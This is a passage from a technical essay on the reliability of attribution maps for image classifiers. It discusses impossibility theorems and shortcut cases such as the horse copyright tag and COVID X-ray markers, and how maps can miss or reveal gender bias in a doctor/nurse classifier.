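and the gradient predicts the direction of the change correctly whenever $\lvert t\rvert < 2\lvert f'(x)\rvert / L$. With a slope of 1 and $L = 10$, any change below 0.2 is safe. With $L = 1{,}000$, the limit is 0.002, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exactly right until the change reaches the next bend, but there may be a bend very close by.

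Sundararajan and colleagues took the opposite view of functions that flatten out, like $\min(2x, 1)$, and count a gradient of zero on the flat part as a failure. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly finds gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on a prediction. In its regression example, the gradient was close to 1 for each feature with a straight-line effect, whatever the feature's value.

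The two verdicts concern different questions. Ancona and colleagues call a method "global" if it measures effects relative to a baseline and "local" if it measures the effect of tiny changes. Both kinds explain a single picture, despite the names. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing methods only with others of the same kind. Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns the use of a global method to answer a local question.

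### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained 10 networks on each dataset, used 20 test examples, and sampled 10 pixels from each image, which makes 2,000 cases per image dataset if they tested every combination. On images, all the attribution methods they tested came close to random guessing.

This is a serious result, because nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method. But a sampled pixel is a hard case, because changing it slightly will usually have a tiny effect on the score, and the direction of that effect may depend on unimportant details. People usually look at the brightest region of an attribution map and want to know what would happen without it.

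The earlier deletion tests suggest that some attributions help predict the effect of large changes to an image, even if they are nearly useless for predicting the effect of a small change to one pixel. Grad-CAM's order of removal beat a random order on the breast scans, and integrated gradients, which unlike Grad-CAM is complete, beat Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16.

### Do the premises fit how people use maps?

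The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rule can't work for every network in a rich class, but it doesn't show that the rule fails on most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but it requires a probability distribution over networks, and nobody knows how to write down the distribution that ordinary training produces. For an engineer examining their own network, the experiments are probably more relevant than the worst case.

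The worst case matters more when the company that built the network also supplies the explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites work on developing models that always come with "harmless" explanations, so a regulator can't assume that the company's network resembles one from ordinary training.

Using regions instead of pixels doesn't avoid the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss groups of features in an appendix, but the one-feature example is enough to show the problem. If $x$ is the visibility of a whole coat, the same three functions are possible, with the same attributions. Regions do have practical advantages, since covering a coat usually has a larger effect than changing one of its pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason to use them. It studies networks whose predictions are sums of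 contributions, and proves that crediting one feature at a time can force an error when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. But those networks sum over groups by design, so this doesn't guarantee that a map made afterwards for a VGG-16 is right.

The strongest objection is that the theorem covers small changes, whereas most users want to know about removal. A complete attribution gives exactly the right answer about removal when there is one feature, but it may not when there are two. The max and min networks have identical attributions but respond in opposite ways to removing the coat. A rule based only on the attributions has to treat both networks alike, so its specificity for removal also can't exceed 1 minus its sensitivity. The objection therefore fails when features can substitute for one another, as several clues in a photograph of a doctor usually can.

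Occlusion gives the right answer in both networks because it measures removal. Ancona and colleagues show how close its formula is to that of integrated gradients. For a black baseline, occlusion's attribution of feature $i$ is

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

where the square brackets mean that only feature $i$ changes. Integrated gradients averages the same gradient while all the features change together. It therefore includes the effect of the coat in pictures where the stethoscope has also faded, which is not what someone who removes only the coat will see.

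*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients and the gradient, all approximate the network with a simpler function. They differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the approximation's error. A user can therefore choose a method based on whether it uses the kind of change they have in mind, which is a better basis than how its maps look.

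### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs to answer it. A single brightness value has only 255 alternatives on the usual scale, so 255 runs are enough to answer a question about it. Integrated gradients can need about as many runs, so testing the network directly doesn't necessarily take more computation.

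When there are too many alternatives to try, the user can sample them. Suppose 1% of the permitted changes would turn "nurse" into "doctor". The probability that 300 random queries find at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If the user finds none, that is good evidence that such changes are rare, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

Testing combinations of patches takes many more runs than testing patches one at a time. For an image of 196 patches, testing the removal of every pair takes 19,110 runs, and testing every combination would take $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for querying can grow exponentially with the number of features. Checking someone else's explanations involves a similar problem. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider outside auditors who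 can query both decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries required.

Direct queries still require someone to choose what replaces the stethoscope, and counterfactual tests for gender or race involve a similar choice.

Since a map covers the whole picture, it can still help someone decide which regions to query. The attributions don't have to be correct for this, because the queries will expose wrong predictions, though a region that the map wrongly leaves dark may never be queried. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more broadly, objecting to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't rely on such methods until researchers have defined perfectly what they measure. This argument reasonably supports using maps to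 generate hypotheses, but not using a map as the only evidence about what would change a decision.

### Follow-ups to 2026

The preprint of the impossibility theorems appeared in December 2022, and no direct published rebuttal seems to have followed. The main follow-up, by Günther and colleagues, reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion, which also covers the gradient. They ask whether an explanation narrows down what the network might be. They start with all the functions that the network could be, given what we already know about it, and keep those that give the right score for the picture, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Then they keep only those that also have the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation is informative if

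$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well functions in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on $n$ randomly chosen inputs. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough. The remaining functions have to be less flexible as a group.

The gradient is highly informative on linear functions, because the score and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, but it is never informative on the set of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. The proof takes any function that matches the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the picture until its gradient there has the required value. If none of the $n$ inputs lies in that region, the function matches the labels as well as before.

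The gradient can be uninformative even for functions that look almost linear. Adding $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 100, so the gradient mostly reflects the ripple. Günther and colleagues prove this for linear functions with small disturbances of this kind.

This is consistent with the gradient's success with very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues ask what happens close to one picture, while Günther and colleagues ask whether the explanation restricts the network's behaviour across many inputs. A gradient can correctly show that darkening a pixel slightly would lower the score, and be useful for that picture, yet be uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. The set of all differentiable functions is also far larger than the set of networks that training is likely to produce, and Günther and colleagues analyse tables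 of data rather than images.

Their positive results are more useful in practice. Gradients are informative if we know that the function's slopes and curvatures are small, and SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A developer can also supply an explanation that holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input instead of at one point. Their title is somewhat too strong, because this last option adds information to the explanation instead of assuming that the whole function is simple. They argue that without such additions, it is hard to accept that local explanations satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

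A 2026 preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, concerns a different failure. It considers models that perform about equally well but rank correlated features differently. Suppose the coat and the stethoscope nearly always appear together, and one network relies more on the coat while another relies more on the stethoscope. A single ranking that puts one above the other can't be faithful to both networks. The preprint proposes averaging attributions over many trained models, which gives such features similar credit but no longer determines which ranks higher. An investigator who wants to know which feature one particular network relies on more couldn't learn that from the average.

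*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests prediction more directly, with language models. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with an explanation of the original answer, which can be a list of feature attributions put into words. The explanation is useful if the guesses improve. The same design would work for the doctor and nurse classifier. People could predict, with and without an attribution map, how covering the stethoscope or the face would change the score. Running the network on the covered pictures would show whether the map had helped.

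## Finding faults in networks with attribution maps

Accuracy tests count wrong answers, so they miss right answers reached for the wrong reason. A classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's tag is right about every tagged horse, and nobody notices the fault until the classifier is given pictures of horses without the tag. An attribution map can expose the fault earlier, because we can make one for correct answers too. The map is useful if it leads someone to test the right part of the picture, even if it doesn't predict exactly how changing that part would affect the score.

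In some well-known cases, the map confirmed a fault that researchers already suspected or had built in themselves, while in others nobody had thought of the fault before seeing a map. The discoveries are better evidence that maps would help an engineer with an unfamiliar network, who doesn't already suspect a particular fault.

### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, trained on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

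Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the wolf-husky classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME maps and answered the questions again.

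| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers learned nothing new from the maps, but about half of the students seem to have discovered the fault through them. No comparison group answered twice without seeing maps, so some of the change may come from taking a second look at the pictures, where the network's two mistakes both pointed to snow. I doubt this explains all of the rise from 12 to 25. But the fault was also unusually easy to spot, since snow is visible, covers a large area and decided almost every answer.

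A text experiment in the same paper is closer to the practical problem, because the classifier with the higher accuracy on held-out data generalised worse. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contained giveaways that would not generalise, such as authors' names, so they trained a second classifier after removing many of these features. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% to 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages.

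### The tag on the horse pictures

An attribution map revealed the fault in the horse classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches and applies a linear rule to the summary.

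The comparison used average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture of a class above all other pictures. Across the 20 classes, the network averaged 72% and the Fisher vector classifier 60%. For "horse" they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the scores gave no reason to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier was identifying horses in an odd way.

In maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's relevance was concentrated on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag. The average map over a sample of horse pictures was bright in the same corner.

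*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a source tag appears in about one-fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the network's. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

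Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier relied mainly on the tag, but this can only be true of the tagged pictures. A rule that used only the tag could rank one-fifth of the horses at the top and would order the rest by chance, so its average precision would be far below 80%. Their later analysis supports this reading. In it, the maps for "horse" fell into four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones.

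*Analyzing Classifiers* also measures how far a classifier relies on an object's surroundings:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance of a pixel outside the object's box}}{\text{average relevance of a pixel inside it}}$$

If the water in a picture averages 0.003 per pixel and the box around the boat averages 0.001, $\mu$ is 3. The Fisher vector classifier had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, and its boat maps mostly highlighted the water. A table of these ratios is a quick way to decide which classes to examine first, but a low ratio doesn't rule out a fault. The same classifier had a low ratio for sheep because it responded to the texture of wool, which lies inside the box, but it largely ignored the animal's shape.

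The 2015 paper concluded that neural networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found a counterexample in a network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. The network accepted only square pictures, so software had added padding at the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

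People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes, one at a time, without noticing the role of the padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes attribution maps for many pictures of one class and groups similar maps together for a person to inspect. A bright border is harder to dismiss as noise when it appears in a whole group of maps than when it appears in one.

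### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what the networks based their decisions on. Their main network was a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional design.

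Like the earlier studies, they took the two classes from different sources. The negative X-rays came from one American hospital, whose collection holds 112,120 images. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of a printed letter, would predict the label perfectly.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and a stricter definition of a positive X-ray, but the gap remained. They therefore had good reason to suspect a shortcut before making attribution maps, but they didn't know which one.

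The maps came from expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as the baselines. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is which), arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues then changed the X-rays to test these suspicions. In one experiment they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the network's log odds of COVID-19, where the odds are the probability of the disease divided by the probability of its absence. The log odds rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280.

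As a control, they repeated the swap with 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. They calculated a p-value as

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is how many of them had a larger effect than the marker. The published values, 0.005 and 0.001, correspond to four larger effects for the negative image and none for the positive one. This control matters because pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a network. The figures describe a single pair of images, however, so they show that markers can have a huge effect but not how often they do.

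The shoulders are perhaps the more interesting result. Patients in the positive images tended to have their shoulders nearer the top of the picture. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. The positive and negative images from Valencia differed in the same way, so this shortcut would have helped the networks there too. An accuracy test in a new hospital can't expose a shortcut that still works there. The maps pointed to this one anyway, which makes it more of a discovery than the search for markers was.

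DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this share rather than measuring it directly. Half of the performance disappeared in new hospitals, and they reason that shortcuts must account for some of the rest. The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts explain all of the lost half.

### A blind test with planted faults

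These cases include only faults that someone found. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

They planted three shortcuts in the training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared in only one class, such as "pre-puberty" in a task of judging age from X-rays of hands. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knees and identifying dog breeds. To check that a network $f$ had learned the shortcut for class $j$, they calculated a spurious score:

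$$P\bigl(f(x \text{ with the shortcut added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

This score is the share of pictures that switch to class $j$ when the shortcut is added, among those that the network had put in another class. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. They then used the similarity measure SSIM to compare maps from the two groups. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

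The known-signal measure (K-SSD) scores how closely a faulty network's map of a picture that contains the shortcut matches an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. It should be high. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) scores how similar the maps from faulty and normal networks are for pictures without the shortcut. If it is high, an engineer who sees only such pictures cannot tell from the maps that the network is faulty. The false-alarm measure (FAM) scores the same similarity for pictures that do contain the shortcut. If it is high, a normal network can look faulty. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

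| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD (should be high) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM (should be low) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM (should be low) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, K-SSD (should be high) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM (should be low) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
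| Blur, FAM (should be low) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the picture contained the tag, the maps of faulty networks highlighted it. None of the methods worked well for the blur, which has no distinct object to highlight. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, which fits its earlier failure in the randomisation test. It tends to trace a printed tag whether or not the network uses the tag.

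The other methods also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps with the ideal map of a faulty network. For the tag on the dog pictures, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. With the plain gradient, it was 0.76 for normal networks, higher than the 0.71 for networks that did rely on the tag. The ideal map is blank almost everywhere, which may raise the similarity for any map that is mostly dark. Even so, a bright tag on one of these maps is weak evidence that the network uses it.

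Adebayo and colleagues read the cause-for-concern values as a sign that maps of ordinary pictures would not alert anyone to a fault. The values for guided backpropagation support this. For the other three methods, the values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three tasks, which is roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps of faulty and normal networks did differ. But the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and an engineer with a single network has no second map for comparison.

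### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible shortcuts.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other types of explanation, or only the network's predictions. The first of these other types ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. The second, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. To test for a hospital tag, for instance, the user collects pictures with tags. TCAV then finds the direction in one of the network's inner layers that separates those pictures from others and measures how the class score changes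 along it.

| Median rating | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that no method was effective for participants who hadn't been told about shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only TCAV led people to reject a faulty network, and only when the shortcut was visible.

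The first half of that conclusion is a little too strong. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions, and the paper marks the difference as statistically significant. The training examples also lowered the normal network's rating, so their result means little. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the faulty network's rating. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still install a network that received a lukewarm recommendation.

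TCAV helped people who had been told what to look for because it gives a separate score for each concept the user thinks of testing. A user who has never thought of tags therefore gets no score for them. TCAV also struggled to detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

These results are consistent with the wolf and husky study. The students in that study saw pictures that contained the snow, and almost half had mentioned it before they saw a map. They were in a much better position to find the fault than an engineer who looks through untagged X-rays without suspecting a tag.

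### Clues that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that maps do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a program that receives a map and guesses whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. If the two types of network produce indistinguishable maps, the program will be right half the time.

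In theory, the program's training loss also measures how different the two sets of maps are. For an ideal program,

$$\text{loss} \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the sets are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. The real programs usually weren't accurate enough for this approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report the share of correct guesses instead.

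For each shortcut they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to classify simple computer-generated shapes. Maps from 70 networks of each type served to train the program, and maps from the remaining 30 of each type served to test it. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unrelated pictures | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, unrelated pictures |
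|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "unrelated pictures" neither contain the shortcut nor belong to the class it favours. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a fault in the maps of unrelated pictures of 3D shapes, but the program was almost always right about them. It also did well on the noise, which covers the whole picture and so, like the blur, can't show up as one bright spot.

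This result is striking, but it doesn't help the engineer with the arthritis network much. The program's makers trained it on 140 networks they had already sorted into faulty and normal, using the same shortcut they later tested it on. To use it for a tag that nobody suspects, someone would first have to train dozens of networks with that tag. The program also classifies a network as faulty or normal without identifying the shortcut. And since the two types of network learned from different training pictures, it may partly have detected traces of that difference instead of reliance on the shortcut.

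Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They tested the known-signal measure on artificial maps, and it gave 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for pure noise. A measure that barely separates the two would be useless. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two pictures of random noise, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. SSIM contains fixed constants, and if the values in both maps are tiny by comparison, it approaches 1 whatever the maps show. The criticism is a good reason to check the scaling before trusting such a score, but it doesn't refute the values in the 2022 paper.

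The two papers are compatible, because the maps can contain traces of a shortcut that a trained program can use even though people usually fail to find an unknown shortcut from them. SpRAy's discovery of the padding falls between these cases, because a program sorted the maps without any information about the fault and a person then recognised it.

### From suspicion to test

The findings support using attribution to check specific suspicions. The data is the best place to start looking for possible faults. If the positive and negative pictures come from different hospitals, the network could be relying on anything that differs between the hospitals. A drop in accuracy on pictures from elsewhere is another warning, and so is an odd group of maps in a SpRAy analysis. Fully automatic searches seem less reliable so far. Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that cuts pictures into segments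 and treats each segment as a possible concept, but it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The next step is to choose pictures that contain the suspect feature, because maps of other pictures are unlikely to reveal it. A random sample can easily miss it. With a tag on one-fifth of the horse pictures, the chance that ten random ones include no tag is

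$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

and with a tag on one picture in a hundred, even 100 random pictures would miss it 37% of the time.

The map should explain the score of the class that the feature favours, even if the network gave a different answer. In the hand X-rays, this means explaining "pre-puberty" for tagged images from every age group. A map explaining "husky" for a dog in the snow might not show the snow, because Grad-CAM and some other methods hide evidence against the chosen class. It also helps to make the same map for a network known not to use the feature. If the tag is equally bright on both maps, the method is probably responding to the tag's sharp edges.

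Whatever the map shows, the investigator still has to test the suspicion by changing the pictures. The investigator removes the feature from pictures that have it and adds it to pictures that don't, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the Ferrari, then repeats the change with random patches of the same size. The spurious score is the fraction of pictures whose classification changes. Suppose that adding a tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays into "pre-puberty", while random patches move only 6. The tag scores 0.90 and the control 0.03, so the network clearly relies on the tag. If the tag moves no more pictures than the random patches do, a bright tag on the map was probably a false alarm.

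The spurious score counts only changed answers, but a feature that shifts every class score without changing many answers can still decide the close cases. Recording the change in the class score as well is therefore useful. Adebayo and colleagues left out networks with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, but many real faults may lie in that range, including the doctor and nurse classifier's partial reliance on gender.

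The maps in the blind test were of little use for features that cover the whole picture, like the blur, so for these it is better to go straight to the intervention. Other features are hard to cut out and paste. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, describes counterfactual tests that change one factor and hold everything else constant. In one of its examples, researchers test networks that classify brain scans by using a generative model to produce versions of a scan with different demographic characteristics. The generative model may change other things in the scan too, so the investigator has to check the altered pictures before drawing conclusions from the score.

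## Evidence from objects and evidence from protected attributes

A hospital tag has no bearing on arthritis, so if a test shows that a network relies on the tag to detect arthritis, that reliance is clearly a flaw. Reliance on faces or hair is harder to judge because they carry information about gender, race and age. Lawyers call these characteristics protected attributes, and basing some decisions on them is illegal or unethical.

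The list of protected attributes varies from law to law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 names nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list that also includes language, political opinion, property and genetic features.

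Neckties are not on any of these lists, but they can be a proxy, a feature that is correlated with a protected attribute. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues note in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* that a necktie is a strong sign of male gender in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Researchers use the legal term "protected attribute" loosely, and in this paper's experiments it refers to the necktie itself. Proxies also occur outside images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

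A photograph shows how someone looks, which may differ from how they identify. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies. A photograph carries evidence mainly about how others see the person. A classifier that "uses gender" therefore uses perceived gender, so a man whose photograph it treats as a woman's can also be harmed by its bias against women.

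### A map on the face

Someone who sees the biased doctor and nurse classifier's map highlight a face will probably conclude that the network used gender. That conclusion depends on three premises. The map must be faithful, which the deletion and randomisation tests can help to check. The highlighted area must carry information about gender, and a face behind a surgical mask and goggles carries much less of it. The network must also respond to that information rather than to glasses, wrinkles, the mask or a cap in the same place.

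The last premise is the only one a map can't support. One network might give a "doctor" score of 1 to anyone who looks male, and another might give 1 to anyone who wears glasses. For a man with glasses, both networks' maps would put all the credit on the face. A very fine map might separate the frames from the jaw, but Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for that. Testing both networks on a woman with glasses would show the difference, because the first would give her 0 and the second would give her 1.

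In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Schrasing Tong and Lalana Kagal fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on photographs of doctors and nurses with different mixes of men and women. They examined 200 Grad-CAM maps for each network, 50 for each combination of job and gender. They counted a map as biased if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear specific to one gender. The table combines their counts for three of the networks.

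| Training pictures | Biased maps, of 200 | Wrong answers among these for female doctors and male nurses | Wrong answers among these for male doctors and female nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors male, all nurses female | 38 | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Men and women balanced | 32 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 18 |
| All doctors female, all nurses male | 38 | 3 of 20 | 11 of 18 |

The first and last networks learned opposite associations between gender and job, yet they have the same number of biased maps. The balanced network has only six fewer, although it was about as accurate on female doctors (82%) as on male ones (79%). The networks differ in which people they misclassify, and finding that out requires knowing each person's job and gender.

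Tong and Kagal infer from the 32 maps that biased features always contribute to some extent, and treat this as noise to subtract. But the network could have been using glasses or a mask, in which case the maps would correctly highlight the face but have nothing to do with gender. The counting rule also inflates the number, because it counts a map that covers both a coat and a face as biased.

The maps of the original doctor and nurse classifier suggest that it relied on gender, and its errors on female doctors and male nurses strengthen that case. Reliance on glasses would explain those errors only if glasses were correlated with gender in the pictures.

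### A map on the coat

Now suppose that the map lies on the white coat. It is tempting to conclude that the network did not use gender, but this can be false even if the map is perfectly faithful. Let $c$ be 1 if the person wears a white coat and 0 otherwise, let $m$ be 1 if the person looks male and 0 otherwise, and let

$$S_{\text{doctor}} = c \times m$$

A man in a coat scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Networks can easily learn such a rule, since a single unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(c + m - 1)$ gives the same four scores. The table shows how integrated gradients divides the score, and the Shapley value divides it the same way.

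| Person | Baseline | Change in score | Credit to the coat | Credit to looking male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a coat | The same man without the coat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man in a coat | Neither feature | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Woman in a coat | Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman in a coat | A man without a coat | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Woman in a coat | A man in a coat | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the baseline removes only the coat, the coat gets all the credit for the man's score. The map correctly shows what the coat added, but the coat added to the score only because he looks male. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the map that the network ignores gender.

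The woman's case is worse. She wears the same coat and scores 0, as does the baseline with neither feature, so there is no difference in score to divide between the features and her map is blank. Yet gender decided her case, because she would have scored 1 if she had looked male. The map misses this because attribution credits features for a change in score, and the injustice here is that the coat did not change hers.

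Comparing her with a man in a coat reveals the cause, but an investigator would choose that baseline only if they already suspected gender. The plain gradient also works in this example. At $c = 1$ and $m = 0$, the gradient is 0 for the coat and 1 for looking male, so the attribution map would highlight her face. In a real network, the gradient for looking male might also be zero. With the ReLU version of the rule, her picture is exactly at the bend, so the result depends on which slope the software uses there.

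A network can also count the same coat for more on a man than on a woman. Suppose that

$$S_{\text{doctor}} = c\,(1 + m)$$

and the "nurse" score is 1.5 for everyone. A man in a coat scores 2 for "doctor" and gets the label "doctor", while a woman in the same coat scores 1 and gets "nurse". If the baseline removes only the coat, all the credit in both "doctor" maps lies on the coat. Software usually stretches each map to the full range of colours, so the two coats would look equally bright, although one has twice the credit of the other. Comparing the unscaled numbers for men and women would expose the difference.

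Clothing can indicate gender through its cut, the side its buttons are on, or the presence of a tie. Sztukiewicz and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles, using training pictures in which they had made smiling correlate with wearing a necktie. Layer-wise relevance propagation maps showed that the tie area affected the network's answers. Some methods for removing bias reduced that area's relevance, and one, A-ClArC, shifted relevance towards the face.

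Shifting relevance from the necktie to the face is an improvement when the task is recognising smiles, because the smile is in the face. But in a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses, the same shift could replace a weak sign of gender with a stronger one. If we measured only how much relevance the necktie had lost, we would count this as a success.

### Headwear, sleeves and skin

Hijabs and surgical caps are both cloth on the head, so a coarse map could look the same for either. Tong and Kagal classified the hijab as a gendered feature and the surgical cap as neutral, because both men and women wear surgical caps. That is reasonable for gender, but a hijab is also directly connected to religion, which all three laws protect, and someone auditing only for gender would miss that connection.

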